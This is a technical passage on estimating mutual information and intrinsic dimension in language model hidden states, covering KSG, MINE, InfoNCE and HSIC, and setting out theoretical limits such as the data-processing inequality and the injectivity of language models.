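Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, in *Estimating Mutual Information* (2004), replaced fixed bins with neighbourhoods around each point that adapt in size to the data. Li and colleagues use this method, known as KSG.

The first step is to measure distances between pairs. The distance between (z, y) and (z′, y′) is the larger of two numbers, the distance from z to z′ and the distance from y to y′. For each of the N pairs, find the k-th nearest neighbour by this measure and call its distance ε. Then count how many other hidden states lie strictly closer to z than ε, ignoring the answers, and call this n_z. Count the answers closer to y than ε, ignoring the hidden states, and call this n_y. The estimate is

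Î = ψ(k) + ψ(N) − average[ψ(n_z + 1) + ψ(n_y + 1)],

where ψ is the digamma function.

The logic is easier to see with ordinary logarithms. About k/N of the pairs are close to this one in both parts, about n_z/N are close in the hidden state, and about n_y/N are close in the answer. If the two parts were independent, the first fraction would be roughly the product of the other two. The logarithm of the actual ratio is

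log [(k/N) / ((n_z/N)(n_y/N))] = log k + log N − log n_z − log n_y,

which has the same form as the KSG formula. A strong relationship means that few states and few answers are close individually without being close together, so n_z and n_y are small and the estimate is high.

The digamma function ψ is the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function, and ψ(n) is close to log n for large n. For positive whole numbers, it can be computed by starting at ψ(1) = −0.577 and applying ψ(n + 1) = ψ(n) + 1/n, which gives ψ(2) = 0.423, ψ(3) = 0.923, ψ(4) = 1.256 and ψ(5) = 1.506. It appears in the estimator because the ball that reaches the k-th neighbour varies randomly in size from sample to sample, and the average logarithm of the probability inside it is exactly ψ(k) − ψ(N).

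Here is a complete calculation for five pairs, with one number for the hidden state, one for the answer, and k = 1.

| Pair | z | y | Nearest neighbour | ε | n_z | n_y | ψ(n_z+1) + ψ(n_y+1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | B | 2 | 1 | 0 | −0.154 |
| B | 1 | 2 | A | 2 | 1 | 0 | −0.154 |
| C | 6 | 6 | D | 3 | 1 | 0 | −0.154 |
| D | 7 | 9 | C | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.846 |
| E | 11 | 11 | D | 4 | 0 | 1 | −0.154 |

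The distance from D to C is 3, the larger of their distances in z (1) and y (3). Only C is less than 3 from D in z, and only E is less than 3 from D in y. C is not counted in y because it is exactly 3 away. The last column averages 0.046, so the estimate is −0.577 + 1.506 − 0.046 = 0.88 nats, or about 1.3 bits.

If the same five z values go with the y values in the order 6, 11, 2, 9, 0, the estimate is −0.32 nats. KSG estimates can be negative, although true mutual information never is. Kraskov and colleagues found that when two variables are independent, the estimates average zero to within statistical error in every case they tried, so the estimates from some samples must be negative. They conjectured that the average is always zero for independent variables but had no proof.

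### Why KSG uses one radius

Mutual information can also be calculated as H(Z) + H(Y) − H(Z,Y), with each entropy estimated separately from neighbour distances. Kraskov and colleagues rejected this method because the distances would differ in size between the three estimates, so the errors wouldn't cancel.

This method could be very inaccurate for hidden states. The neighbour-based entropy estimate for a D-dimensional vector contains the term D × average log ε. *Information Theory Filters for Wavelet Packet Coefficient Selection*, which concerns acoustic signals from corroding metal, uses such estimates to measure information about a class label by subtracting the entropy within each class from the entropy of all the data. Suppose we did this for hidden states with D = 4,096 that lie on a 20-dimensional surface, with four equally common labels unrelated to them. Each class has a quarter of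 the points, so its neighbour distances are larger by a factor of 4^(1/20), or about 7%. This raises the estimated entropy within each class by 4,096 times the logarithm of that factor, or 284 nats. The correction for the smaller sample lowers it by only log 4, or 1.4 nats, because the formula assumes that the points fill all 4,096 dimensions. The estimated mutual information would be about −282 nats, when the correct value is zero.

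KSG uses the same ε for the hidden state, the answer and the pair they form, so the terms containing the dimension D cancel and the formula does not require its value. KSG still assumes that the densities are roughly constant out to the k-th neighbour, which may be far away in high-dimensional data. Kraskov and colleagues also give a second version of the formula, with separate side lengths for the two variables, and prefer it for very high dimensions. Li and colleagues use the first version.

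Choosing k involves the same compromise as in the Levina–Bickel estimator. Kraskov and colleagues recommend values from 2 to 4 for measuring the strength of a relationship, and Li and colleagues use 5. For testing only whether two variables are related, Kraskov and colleagues suggest a much larger k, up to half the sample, because the systematic error vanishes when the variables are independent.

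Recoding a variable doesn't change the true mutual information, but it does change the KSG estimate. On one skewed distribution, KSG failed when Kraskov and colleagues applied it directly but gave excellent results after they took logarithms of both variables. The estimate also depends on the scale of the hidden states relative to the answers, and its maximum grows only logarithmically with the sample size.

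### When the answer is a label

KSG assumes that both variables are continuous, but answers are often discrete. Even when the answers are embedded as text, all problems whose answer is "2" have exactly the same y. *Quantifying the informativity of emission lines to infer physical conditions* (2024) warns that duplicates can significantly bias neighbour-based estimates, although the bias is smaller for KSG than for estimating each entropy separately. Kraskov and colleagues break ties by adding noise of around 10⁻¹⁰ to the data. This makes the neighbour counts well defined, but the underlying labels are still discrete.

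Ross adapted the method to labels. For each hidden state, find the k-th nearest neighbour among the states with the same label. Then count how many states of any label are at least as close, including that neighbour, and call this m. If N_y is the number of states with this label, the estimate is

Î = ψ(N) + ψ(k) − average[ψ(N_y) + ψ(m)].

Suppose there are 1,000 hidden states, 250 for each of four labels, and k = 3. If the labels occupy separate regions, the third neighbour with the same label is also the third neighbour overall, so m = 3. The estimate is then ψ(1000) − ψ(250) = 1.39 nats, or 2 bits, the maximum for four equally common labels. If m were 6 at every point, meaning about half of each state's close neighbours shared its label, the estimate would drop to 0.60 nats. For unrelated labels, m would usually be around 12 and the estimate would be near zero.

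The KSG formula gives the same result on embedded labels as Ross's formula if the distance between different labels is larger than the distance between neighbouring hidden states. If the labels are closer than that, KSG can't distinguish them.

Some data mix continuous variation with exact repeats of whole pairs. *Estimating Mutual Information for Discrete-Continuous Mixtures* (Gao, Kannan and colleagues, 2017) shows that KSG is biased on such data however large the sample. The paper's estimator changes k when the distance from a pair to its k-th neighbour is zero, replacing it with the number of pairs that coincide exactly with that pair. Otherwise k stays the same. The estimate provably converges to the true value under mild conditions, with k growing slowly as the sample grows. On purely discrete data the method amounts to counting, and on purely continuous data it is essentially KSG.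 It therefore suits short mathematical answers, some of which repeat, better than KSG with added noise does. However, the proof of convergence concerns unlimited data and doesn't establish how large the error is for a few hundred vectors of 4,096 numbers.

### MINE: scoring real and shuffled pairs

Neural estimators train a network to distinguish real pairs of hidden states and answers from shuffled ones, rather than using distances between neighbours. The more easily the network can tell real pairs from shuffled ones, the higher the mutual information must be.

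Let T(z,y) be any function that gives a pair a score. A result of Monroe Donsker and S. R. Srinivasa Varadhan implies that

I(Z;Y) ≥ average of T over real pairs − log(average of e^T over shuffled pairs).

The second term prevents T from giving every pair a high score. The two sides are equal when T is log[p(z,y) / (p(z) p(y))] plus a constant.

In the earlier four-option example, A and B go with the left region, C and D go with the right, and the mutual information is 1 bit, or 0.69 nats. Half of the shuffled pairs match this rule. If T is 1 for a matching pair and 0 for any other, the first average is 1, because real pairs always match. The second average is (e + 1)/2, whose logarithm is 0.62, so the bound is 1 − 0.62 = 0.38 nats. The best T is log 2 for matching pairs and minus infinity for the rest, which gives a bound of log 2 − log 1 = 0.69 nats, the true value.

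MINE, the method of Belghazi and colleagues, uses a neural network for T and trains it to maximize the bound. Each training step takes a batch of real pairs, makes shuffled pairs by giving each hidden state the answer from another pair, and changes the weights in the direction that increases the bound. Taking the logarithm of an average over a small batch biases this direction, so Belghazi and colleagues smooth the average over many batches. For pairs of 20-dimensional Gaussian variables, MINE's estimates were much closer to the true values than KSG's.

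The bound holds for averages over the whole distribution, but it can fail with a finite sample. A network with enough capacity can memorise which answer goes with which hidden state, then score the real pairs high and all other combinations low. Even if Z and Y are independent, memorising a sample of 1,000 pairs can push the estimate to log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, when the shuffled average covers every combination of a state and an answer. Evaluating T on pairs the network didn't see in training guards against this.

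Belghazi and colleagues prove that MINE converges to the true value given a suitable network and enough data. The number of samples their theorem requires grows faster than the number of weights in the network. If the input is a 4,096-number hidden state, a network with just 100 units in its first layer has over 400,000 weights, while reasoning datasets usually have hundreds or thousands of questions. MINE may work with less data, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. *Neural Estimation and Optimization of Directed Information over Continuous Spaces* (2022) cites a different error bound, for networks with one hidden layer, in which the part due to limited data grows as D^(3/2)/√n, where D is the dimension and n is the number of samples. Doubling D then takes eight times as many samples to keep that part the same.

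The average of e^T can depend on a few shuffled pairs with high scores, which makes the estimate vary a lot from batch to batch. According to *CCMI* (2019), estimates of this type are also very sensitive to network size, batch size and learning rate. Two groups could therefore get different values from the same hidden states.

### InfoNCE and its ceiling

InfoNCE, which Aaron van den Oord, Yazhe Li and Oriol Vinyals introduced in 2018, is a matching test. Take a batch of K pairs. For each hidden state, a network f scores all K answers in the batch, and the scores become probabilities:

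qᵢ = e^f(zᵢ,yᵢ) / [e^f(zᵢ,y₁) + … + e^f(zᵢ,y_K)].

Here qᵢ is the probability that the network gives to the answer that really belongs to zᵢ. Training maximises the average of log qᵢ, and the estimate is

I(Z;Y) ≥ log K + average of log qᵢ.

If the network guesses at random, qᵢ = 1/K and the estimate is zero. With K = 4 and qᵢ = 0.7 for every pair, the estimate is ln 4 + ln 0.7 = 1.39 − 0.36 = 1.03 nats.

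Since qᵢ is a probability, its logarithm can't be positive, so the estimate can't exceed log K. With a batch of K = 256, the limit is 5.5 nats, or 8 bits, even if the true value is 50 bits. Picking one answer out of 256 takes at most 8 bits of information, so we can't tell from a perfect score on the test how much more the hidden state contains. Showing that two variables share 20 bits would require a batch of more than a million.

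InfoNCE's log K limit matters for text embeddings or hidden states, where almost every value is different, but not for a four-way label, whose mutual information can't exceed 2 bits. If InfoNCE gives nearly log K at every layer, the flat curve reflects the batch size, and the layers could still differ in mutual information above that limit. InfoNCE's estimates do, however, usually vary much less between batches than MINE's.

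### HSIC: dependence without bits

Qian and colleagues compute a substitute for mutual information, the Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), but still call it mutual information. HSIC measures whether examples with similar hidden states also tend to have similar answers.

It starts from a kernel, a function that converts distance into similarity. The Gaussian kernel is

k(x,x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2σ²),

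which is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly it falls. For n pairs, let K_Z be the n × n table of similarities between the hidden states and K_Y the same table for the answers. Multiplying a table on both sides by the matrix H = I − (1/n)𝟏𝟏ᵀ, where I is the identity matrix and 𝟏 is a column of ones, subtracts its row and column averages. HSIC is then

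HSIC = tr(K_Z H K_Y H) / (n − 1)²,

where tr means the sum of the diagonal entries. This is the same as multiplying the two centred tables entry by entry, adding up the products and dividing by (n − 1)². If similarity between hidden states goes with similarity between answers, the products are mostly positive and the sum is large.

Like mutual information, HSIC is zero exactly when the variables are independent, provided it uses a Gaussian kernel and unlimited data. It therefore detects curved relationships that a correlation coefficient misses. It is also easy to compute and requires no training.

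The size of HSIC, however, can't be interpreted in bits. Suppose Z and Y are the same fair coin flip, with the two outcomes encoded as vectors 100 units apart. Their mutual information is 1 bit, while their HSIC is (1 − a)²/4, where a is the kernel's value for two points 100 apart. HSIC is 0.187 with σ = 50 and 0.00024 with σ = 400, almost 800 times smaller. Qian and colleagues searched for σ over this same range. Making all the vectors eight times longer with σ fixed at 400 would have the same effect as reducing σ to 50, so a model with longer hidden states can have a higher HSIC without containing more information.

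Values from different models are therefore not comparable without further normalisation. The averages that Qian and colleagues report range from 0.04 for a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama to about 4 for a reasoning model based on Qwen2.5-32B, but this does not mean that the second has a hundred times as much information about the answers. With a Gaussian kernel, the formula above always gives a value below 1, so their calculation must include some other step to produce the higher values. The formula also needs more than one pair, but Qian and colleagues plot curves for individual problems, where each step has only one state and one answer. The n observations must then come from somewhere else, perhaps the coordinates of the two vectors, and the result would not measure how states and answers vary together across problems.

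Researchers often address the scale problem by dividing HSIC by the geometric mean of each variable's HSIC with itself, which gives a number between 0 and 1. If they also set σ in proportion to the typical distance between points, scaling all the vectors equally no longer changes the result. The result still isn't mutual information, so the limits on error rates that Qian and colleagues derive from mutual information don't apply to it.

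### Usable information

Shannon's mutual information doesn't depend on how hard the information is to extract. For example, a ciphertext and its key together contain as much information about an answer as the plain text does, even for someone who doesn't know how to decrypt it. For a reasoning model, whether the later layers can easily extract the answer from a hidden state may be more relevant.

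Yilun Xu and colleagues defined a quantity for this in 2020. They first choose a family V of allowed decoders, such as all linear classifiers. A decoder, often called a probe, receives a hidden state and gives a probability to each possible answer. Its loss is the average of −log q, where q is the probability it gives to the correct answer. Usable information is the reduction in the lowest achievable loss when the decoder can see the hidden state:

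I_V(Z→Y) = (lowest loss without Z) − (lowest loss with Z).

If four answers are equally common, the loss from predicting the answer without the hidden state is 2 bits. If the best linear probe has a loss of 1.3 bits, the hidden state has 0.7 bits of linearly usable information about the answer. When any decoder is allowed, the same calculation gives Shannon's mutual information.

Mutual information and linearly usable information can differ completely. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates, each independently equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the answer is "yes" when they are equal. The state determines the answer, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But no straight line separates (+1, +1) and (−1, −1) from (+1, −1) and (−1, +1). The best linear probe gives each answer a probability of one half, so the linearly usable information is zero. If the next layer multiplies the two coordinates,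 a linear probe can read the answer from the product, and the usable information rises to 1 bit.

Shannon's quantity can't increase in this way, because a function of Z can't contain more information about Y than Z does (the data-processing inequality). In a network without randomness, its true value may even be infinite or the same at every layer, so usable information can describe progress in a computation that Shannon's quantity doesn't capture. The disadvantage of usable information is that it depends on V, so "the information at layer 20" has no definite value until the researcher specifies the probe. It is also not symmetric, since predicting the answer from the hidden state can be easier than predicting the hidden state from the answer.

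Researchers train the probe on some questions and measure its loss on others. This split is essential for hidden states because, with 4,096 coordinates and 500 questions, a linear probe can usually fit any labels on the training questions, even random ones. The average reduction in loss on new questions is a lower bound on both usable information and mutual information, because the best possible probe would do at least as well. A poor probe can give a negative value, which means only that it predicted worse than the label frequencies alone.

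### Compressing the data first

The data-processing inequality also justifies compressing the hidden states Z to a few numbers before estimating their mutual information with the answer Y. If g(Z) is the compressed version, then I(g(Z);Y) ≤ I(Z;Y). A neighbour-based method is more reliable on ten numbers than on 4,096, and the two sides of the inequality stay close if the compression keeps most of the information about Y. The reasoning-manifold hypothesis suggests that a few numbers may be enough, since states near a low-dimensional surface can be described with few coordinates.

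Principal component analysis is the easiest way to compress, but it keeps the directions with the most variance, which may not be the ones related to the answer. If topic and writing style account for most of the variation between hidden states, the first ten components may describe those and leave out a small difference between right and wrong results. In 2024, Gokul Gowri and colleagues instead trained networks to compress each of two variables into a short vector from which other networks could reconstruct both variables. They then applied KSG to the vectors. This method favours features that the variables share.

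Training the compression on the answers carries the same risk as training a probe. A linear map from 4,096 coordinates to one can place 500 hidden states in almost any order, so it can make them match their answers perfectly even if the two are unrelated. The KSG estimate on the compressed data would then be high. To avoid this, one has to fit the compression on one set of questions and estimate the mutual information on another. The inequality I(g(Z);Y) ≤ I(Z;Y) is also guaranteed only for the true values, and the KSG estimate of I(g(Z);Y) can still be too high or too low.

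## What theory says the true values must be

The estimators in the last two sections return a number for any set of vectors, but theory restricts what the correct number can be. Under the strict definitions, a language model's hidden states have intrinsic dimension zero at every layer, and their mutual information with the correct answer is usually the same at every layer. Published estimates of dimension are above zero, and published estimates of mutual information vary between layers, so they must be measuring something else, or the same quantities in a looser sense.

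### A layer cannot add dimensions

A function is Lipschitz if, for some constant L, the distance between any two outputs is at most L times the distance between their inputs. Schulte and Rügamer prove that such a function cannot raise the pointwise dimension. Linear and convolutional layers, the usual activation functions, softmax, pooling, normalisation and residual additions are all Lipschitz, and so is any composition of them. The dimension of the data therefore cannot rise from one layer to the next, but it can fall, for example when a layer collapses a sheet into a line.

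The proof uses the balls from the definition of pointwise dimension. Take a point x in one layer and its image y = f(x) in the next. Every point within ρ of x lands within Lρ of y, so the ball around y holds at least as much of the data as the ball around x:

m_y(Lρ) ≥ m_x(ρ).

On a d-dimensional surface, the right-hand side shrinks in proportion to ρᵈ. The mass around y can't shrink faster than that, and a high dimension means fast shrinking. To get the dimension itself, take logarithms and divide by log(Lρ). This is negative for small ρ, so the inequality reverses:

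log m_y(Lρ) / log(Lρ) ≤ log m_x(ρ) / (log ρ + log L).

As ρ goes to zero, log ρ goes to minus infinity, so the constant log L becomes negligible by comparison. The dimension at y is therefore at most the dimension at x.

However, the effect of L, like that of the constant in front of rᵈ, fades slowly as the radius shrinks. For a sheet of area 1 and L = 10, the right-hand side is 2.50 when the ball around y has a radius of 0.001, 2.25 at 10⁻⁶ and 2.13 at 10⁻¹². The theorem concerns the limit, but stretching still affects the result at any radius a real sample can resolve.

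Without the limit on stretching, a function can increase the dimension. Schulte and Rügamer show that functions satisfying only the weaker condition ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖^α, with α below 1, can multiply the dimension by at most 1/α. For example, a space-filling curve with α = ½ turns a one-dimensional line into a two-dimensional square.

The result also holds when the data occupy several disconnected manifolds, because pointwise dimension is local and the proof applies to each manifold. Schulte and Rügamer prove the same result for the Hausdorff dimension, an older definition based on covering a set with small pieces. The Hausdorff dimension of a union of manifolds is the dimension of the highest-dimensional manifold.

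Standard self-attention is Lipschitz only if its inputs are bounded. Its weights come from products of pairs of input vectors, so the longer the vectors are, the more a small change in one of them can alter the output. This restriction is mild in practice, since most current language models normalise the vectors just before each attention step. Operations whose output jumps, such as rounding or choosing the top few options, are not Lipschitz. Mixture-of-experts models contain such jumps because they send each token to a few of many subnetworks. Schulte and Rügamer suggest restricting the theorem to a part of the data on which every layer is Lipschitz, and one could also treat the regions between the jumps separately.

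### Which point clouds the theorem covers

The theorem applies when each point in a second cloud is a function of the matching point in the first. Convolutional networks for images, such as AlexNet and VGG, meet this condition because a point is the whole activity of one layer, and the next layer computes its activity from that alone. The true dimension therefore can't rise from one layer to the next, yet estimates for these networks rise in the early layers. A constant bias couldn't turn a flat or falling sequence into a rising one, so Schulte and Rügamer conclude that the estimates do not track the true dimension even in relative terms.

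They draw the same conclusion for language models, from clouds of last-token states. But the theorem covers the function from the full set of states in one layer to the full set in the next. It does not cover the last-token state alone, because attention makes that state depend on earlier positions too, so the last-token state in one layer does not determine the one in the next.

Schulte and Rügamer do not address this gap, but a simple example suggests that a last-token cloud can gain dimensions without violating the theorem. In an idealised language, token vectors vary continuously and every text has two tokens. The vector of the first can be anywhere on a 20-dimensional surface, and the second is always a full stop. Before the first layer, the last-token cloud is a single point, so its dimension is 0. Attention then adds a weighted average of both positions to the full stop's vector, which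 now varies with the first token, so the cloud's dimension can rise to 20. The two states together have dimension 20 before and after, as the theorem requires. The dimension of the last-token cloud can therefore exceed its value one layer earlier, but not the dimension of the whole input. With 19 freely varying tokens before the full stop, that limit would be 380.

Vision transformers are an even clearer case. Schulte and Rügamer represent each image by its class token, an extra vector that is identical for every image at the input. The class tokens therefore start as a single point, which has dimension zero, so their dimension can only increase from there.

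Mean pooling violates the condition even without attention. Suppose each text has two hidden states, the numbers a and −a, where a varies across texts between 0 and 1. The average is always 0, so the pooled cloud is one point. If the next layer squares every number, which is a Lipschitz operation on this range, the average becomes a² and the cloud becomes a line segment. The theorem also doesn't cover clouds made of the tokens of a single text or the successive states of a chain of thought, because each state depends on earlier positions as well as its own.

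This exception may not fully explain the rises measured in language models. If a single attention step makes the last state depend on everything in the text, most of the true rise should happen at the first layer, but measured rises usually continue over many layers. The true rise can be slower in special cases. For example, if all the token vectors lie in one 20-dimensional plane, their weighted average also lies in that plane, and later non-linear steps are needed to raise the dimension above 20. The theorem and the exception therefore leave open whether a rising profile in a language model is correct.

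### The exact dimension of text is zero

Schulte and Rügamer's second result relies on text being discrete. A language model has a finite vocabulary and every prompt has a finite length, so all possible prompts can be put in a list, shortest first. Each prompt yields a finite number of hidden states at a given layer, so the states can be listed too. Any set whose members can be listed has a Hausdorff dimension of zero, even the set of fractions between 0 and 1, which leaves no visible gaps on the line. The set of hidden states at that layer therefore has dimension zero.

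The pointwise dimension is also zero. If a state has probability c, the ball of radius r around it has mass m(r) of at least c, however small r is. For a prompt with probability 10⁻²⁰, the quotient log m(r) / log r is therefore at most 2 at a radius of 10⁻¹⁰, 0.2 at 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and 0.02 at 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The proof holds for any function from prompts to vectors, so it assumes nothing about attention.

A stored photograph, like a text, is one of finitely many possible files. Schulte and Rügamer argue that images differ from text because the file approximates the light recorded by the camera, which varies continuously. There is no such continuous variation between one word and another.

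The exact dimension is zero at every layer of a language model, so the first theorem is trivially true and rules out nothing that the second doesn't already rule out. To discuss a rise or fall in dimension, we have to replace the real set of prompts with a continuous idealisation, and then the exception for single positions applies.

### Dimension at a finite scale

A defender of the estimates can reply that nobody was trying to measure the limit. A square grid of a million points has dimension zero, but doubling the radius of a circle that contains several hundred of them roughly quadruples the number of points inside. It is accurate and useful to call the grid two-dimensional at that scale. Cheng and colleagues have this kind of dimension in mind when they look for a range of distances over which the estimate is steady.

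The reply is sound, but it gives up the guarantee that the Lipschitz theorem provides. An appendix to *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) had already noted that intrinsic dimension cannot rise with depth for smooth manifolds, and explained how a finite sample can make the estimate rise anyway. Suppose 1,000 points lie on a strip 1 unit wide and a million units long. Neighbours are typically hundreds of units apart, much further than the strip is wide, so a neighbour-based estimate gives about 1. If the next layer shortens the strip to a length of 1, the points fill a square and the estimate rises to about 2. The true dimension is 2 before and after, and the layer is Lipschitz because it moves no two points further apart.

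On this reading, a profile can rise because the cloud's shape has really changed, with its spread becoming more equal across existing directions, but not because the cloud has gained new directions. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (2026) distinguishes an estimator's behaviour from the dimension of the representation, and uses profiles from convolutional networks to study both geometry and calibration.

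Schulte and Rügamer propose that a reliable estimator's values should never rise across the layers of a Lipschitz network, which they describe as a necessary but not sufficient condition. This is a fair test for an estimator of the true dimension applied to whole layers. It is too strict for finite-scale dimension, which would rise for the strip, and it is the wrong test for last-token clouds.

### Information cannot increase either

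For mutual information, the data-processing inequality plays the same role as the Lipschitz theorem, and it needs no limit on stretching. If X is a network's input, Y the correct answer and T₁, T₂ and so on the successive layers, then

I(X;Y) ≥ I(T₁;Y) ≥ I(T₂;Y) ≥ …

*Information Bottleneck* (2021) states the inequality in this setting, where each layer is a function of the one before. Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, derives the reason by splitting information into a part that a summary keeps and a part that it loses. For a layer Z and any function g of it,

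I(Z;Y) = I(g(Z);Y) + I(Z;Y | g(Z)).

The last term is the information Z gives about Y beyond what g(Z) already gives. It can't be negative, which gives the inequality. One of Chedid's examples has two equally likely contexts and two possible next tokens. The first context gives the tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the second reverses them. A representation that maps both contexts to the same vector loses all 0.368 nats of information about the next token, and no later layer can recover it.

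Here too, the inequality applies to all positions taken together, and the information at a single position may increase. If every question ends in a question mark, the last-token vector before the first layer is the same for all of them and has no information about the answer. After attention, it may have the full 2 bits of a four-option label. An increase at the last token means that information has moved there from other positions.

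### Networks without randomness

A trained network with fixed settings always produces the same hidden state from the same input. For a continuous input, this usually makes the mutual information between the input and a layer infinite. For example, if X is a single number between 0 and 1 and a layer computes T = tanh(X), each further decimal digit of T gives roughly one more digit of X, or about 3.3 bits, and the exact value of T has infinitely many digits.

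In 2017 Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby reported that during training, networks first fit their data and then compress it, with the mutual information between input and layer falling in the second phase. According to *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Andrew Saxe and colleagues repeated the study in 2018 with a different activation function, ReLU, and the compression disappeared. They also pointed out that the true mutual information is infinite in a deterministic network.

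*Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Amjad and Geiger, 2018) proves that the mutual information between a network's input and its representation is infinite for almost every choice of weights, under conditions on the activation functions and the widths of the layers. An estimate from a sample then depends more on the estimator and the dataset than on the true value.

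If the input comes from a finite list, the mutual information is finite but constant. In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) show that with strictly increasing activation functions such as tanh, different inputs get different hidden states for all but a negligible set of weights. The hidden state then determines the input, so I(X;T) equals the entropy H(X) whatever the network has learned. A footnote in *Convergence of Smoothed Empirical Measures with Applications to Entropy Estimation* (2019) adds that this holds even for a layer with a single neuron, because one real number can take a different value for each input.

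The network in the 2017 study had 4,096 possible inputs, so the true value was ln 4,096, or about 8.3 nats, throughout training. Goldfeld and colleagues recomputed the binned estimates with smaller and smaller bins and found that the curves approached this constant. With larger bins, the estimates fell because training moved inputs of the same class closer together, so more of them landed in the same bin. The fall reported in the earlier studies therefore reflected a real change in the geometry of the layers, rather than a loss of mutual information.

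Adding noise makes the quantity informative again. Goldfeld and colleagues add independent Gaussian noise to each neuron, so that hidden states closer together than the scale of the noise become hard to tell apart. Suppose a neuron has four equally likely inputs, three from one class and one from another. While all four outputs are well separated, the mutual information with the input is ln 4, or 1.39 nats. If training merges the three outputs of the same class, the mutual information falls to 0.56 nats.

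In tests on handwritten digits, adding noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.1 left validation errors at about 50, while a standard deviation of 0.5 raised them to about 2,200. The experimenter still has to choose the noise level, which plays the same role as the distance scale in a dimension estimate. The bound on the estimator's error also grows exponentially with the number of neurons, which makes it useless for hidden states with 4,096 coordinates. Even for one small network, the bound required 4 billion samples, although 4 million were enough in practice.

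### Information about the answer

These results concern information about the input, whereas the claims about reasoning concern information about the correct answer. The two are closely linked. Suppose that every question has one correct answer and that different questions get different hidden states. The state then identifies the question, the question fixes the answer, and no uncertainty remains:

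I(Z;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z) = H(Y) − 0 = H(Y).

For a four-option test with equally common correct answers, the mutual information between a layer's state and the correct answer is 2 bits at every layer where each question produces a distinct state. This includes early layers, before the model has worked out anything, and it holds even for a model that gets every question wrong. A chain of thought doesn't change the value, because the text that leads to its last state includes the question.

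Artemy Kolchinsky and colleagues reach the same value with a different argument in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (2018). If a network never makes an error, its output determines the answer. By the data-processing inequality, every earlier layer must determine it too, so I(T;Y) = H(Y) at every layer. This argument allows different inputs to share a state, but it requires a perfect network. The argument from distinct states holds at any level of accuracy, so it is a stronger objection to using exact mutual information as a sign of good reasoning.

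### Do different prompts get different states?

Several components of language models can map different inputs to the same output, so it was an open question whether different prompts always lead to different internal states. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that, with probability one, two different prompts have different last-token states. Their theorem covers models that generate text from left to right, have smooth activation functions, start from random weights and train for any finite number of gradient steps of ordinary size.

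The proof treats the squared distance between the states of two prompts as a function of the model's weights. This function is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing one setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different states. In this setting, the last position attends almost entirely to the first token that differs. Random initial weights fall outside the set of volume zero with probability one. A gradient step can't map a region with positive volume into a set of volume zero, so training doesn't move the weights there either.

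Experiments by Nikolaou and colleagues support this. They compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two states closer than 10⁻⁶, their threshold for a collision, at any layer of any model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer, 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 in the last. They also wrote an algorithm that reconstructs a prompt exactly from the hidden states at all positions of a layer. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small in an average of 28 seconds. Recovering the text from the last token's state alone is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method to future work.

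Distinct states can still be extremely close. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) compares a long text with the same text after its final token is repeated once. If the influence of positional information fades with distance, the two last-token states become arbitrarily close as the text grows. Once they are closer than the computer's rounding error, they become indistinguishable in practice. Coarse rounding has a similar effect. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) finds no collisions in Llama 3 and Qwen models at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but a modest number at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers.

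The theorem covers last-token states but not mean-pooled ones. However, two inputs would have exactly the same mean-pooled state only by coincidence, since each state has thousands of coordinates, and the argument about the answer's entropy holds for any dataset without such ties. For ordinary reasoning benchmarks, the exact mutual information between hidden states and correct answers is therefore H(Y) from the first attention layer onwards. If an estimate differs between layers, or between a model that solves the problems and one that doesn't, the difference must come from how easily the estimator can detect the relationship. For neighbour-based and binned estimates, this depends largely on whether states with the same answer lie close together, which may well be worth measuring but is a property of the states' geometry rather than of how much information they contain.

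Tiago Pimentel and Ryan Cotterell start from the same problem in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021). The representations that a language model computes from a sentence contain exactly as much information about any task as the sentence itself, yet they are far more useful. Pimentel and Cotterell therefore measure information from the point of view of an observer who has seen only limited data. The data-processing inequality doesn't hold for this quantity, so, like usable information, it can rise from one layer to the next.

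### How much information a sample can prove

Even where the true mutual information is large and meaningful, a sample can prove only a small part of it. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider any method that takes N pairs and returns a lower bound, and that is right at least 99% of the time whatever the distribution of the data. For N of at least 50, they prove that on any data the returned value will, with a probability of at least 96%, be no more than

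2 ln N + 5 nats.

This is 18.8 nats for 1,000 pairs and 23.4 nats for 10,000. Proving that two variables share 100 nats would take more than 10²⁰ pairs.

The proof compares two distributions that produce similar samples. In the first, a variable has a very large number of rare values and therefore a very high entropy. The second keeps the common values and their probabilities but divides the remaining probability among only about N² rare values. In a sample of N, the rare values will probably all be different in both cases, so the pattern of repeats is the same and no method can distinguish the two distributions. The entropy of the second is at most about 2 ln N plus a constant. A method that is reliable for the second must return a value below that, so it will usually do the same for the first. Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of either variable, so the limit applies to it as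 well.

The bound that MINE maximises has an even lower limit, ln N, because a few high-scoring pairs can dominate its average over shuffled pairs. A type of pair with probability 1/N has at least a one-in-four chance of not appearing in N draws, so any reliable bound has to allow for high scores missing from the sample. McAllester and Stratos also found a mistake in Belghazi and colleagues' proof of how many samples MINE needs. In the corrected proof, that number grows exponentially with the range of scores the network can give.

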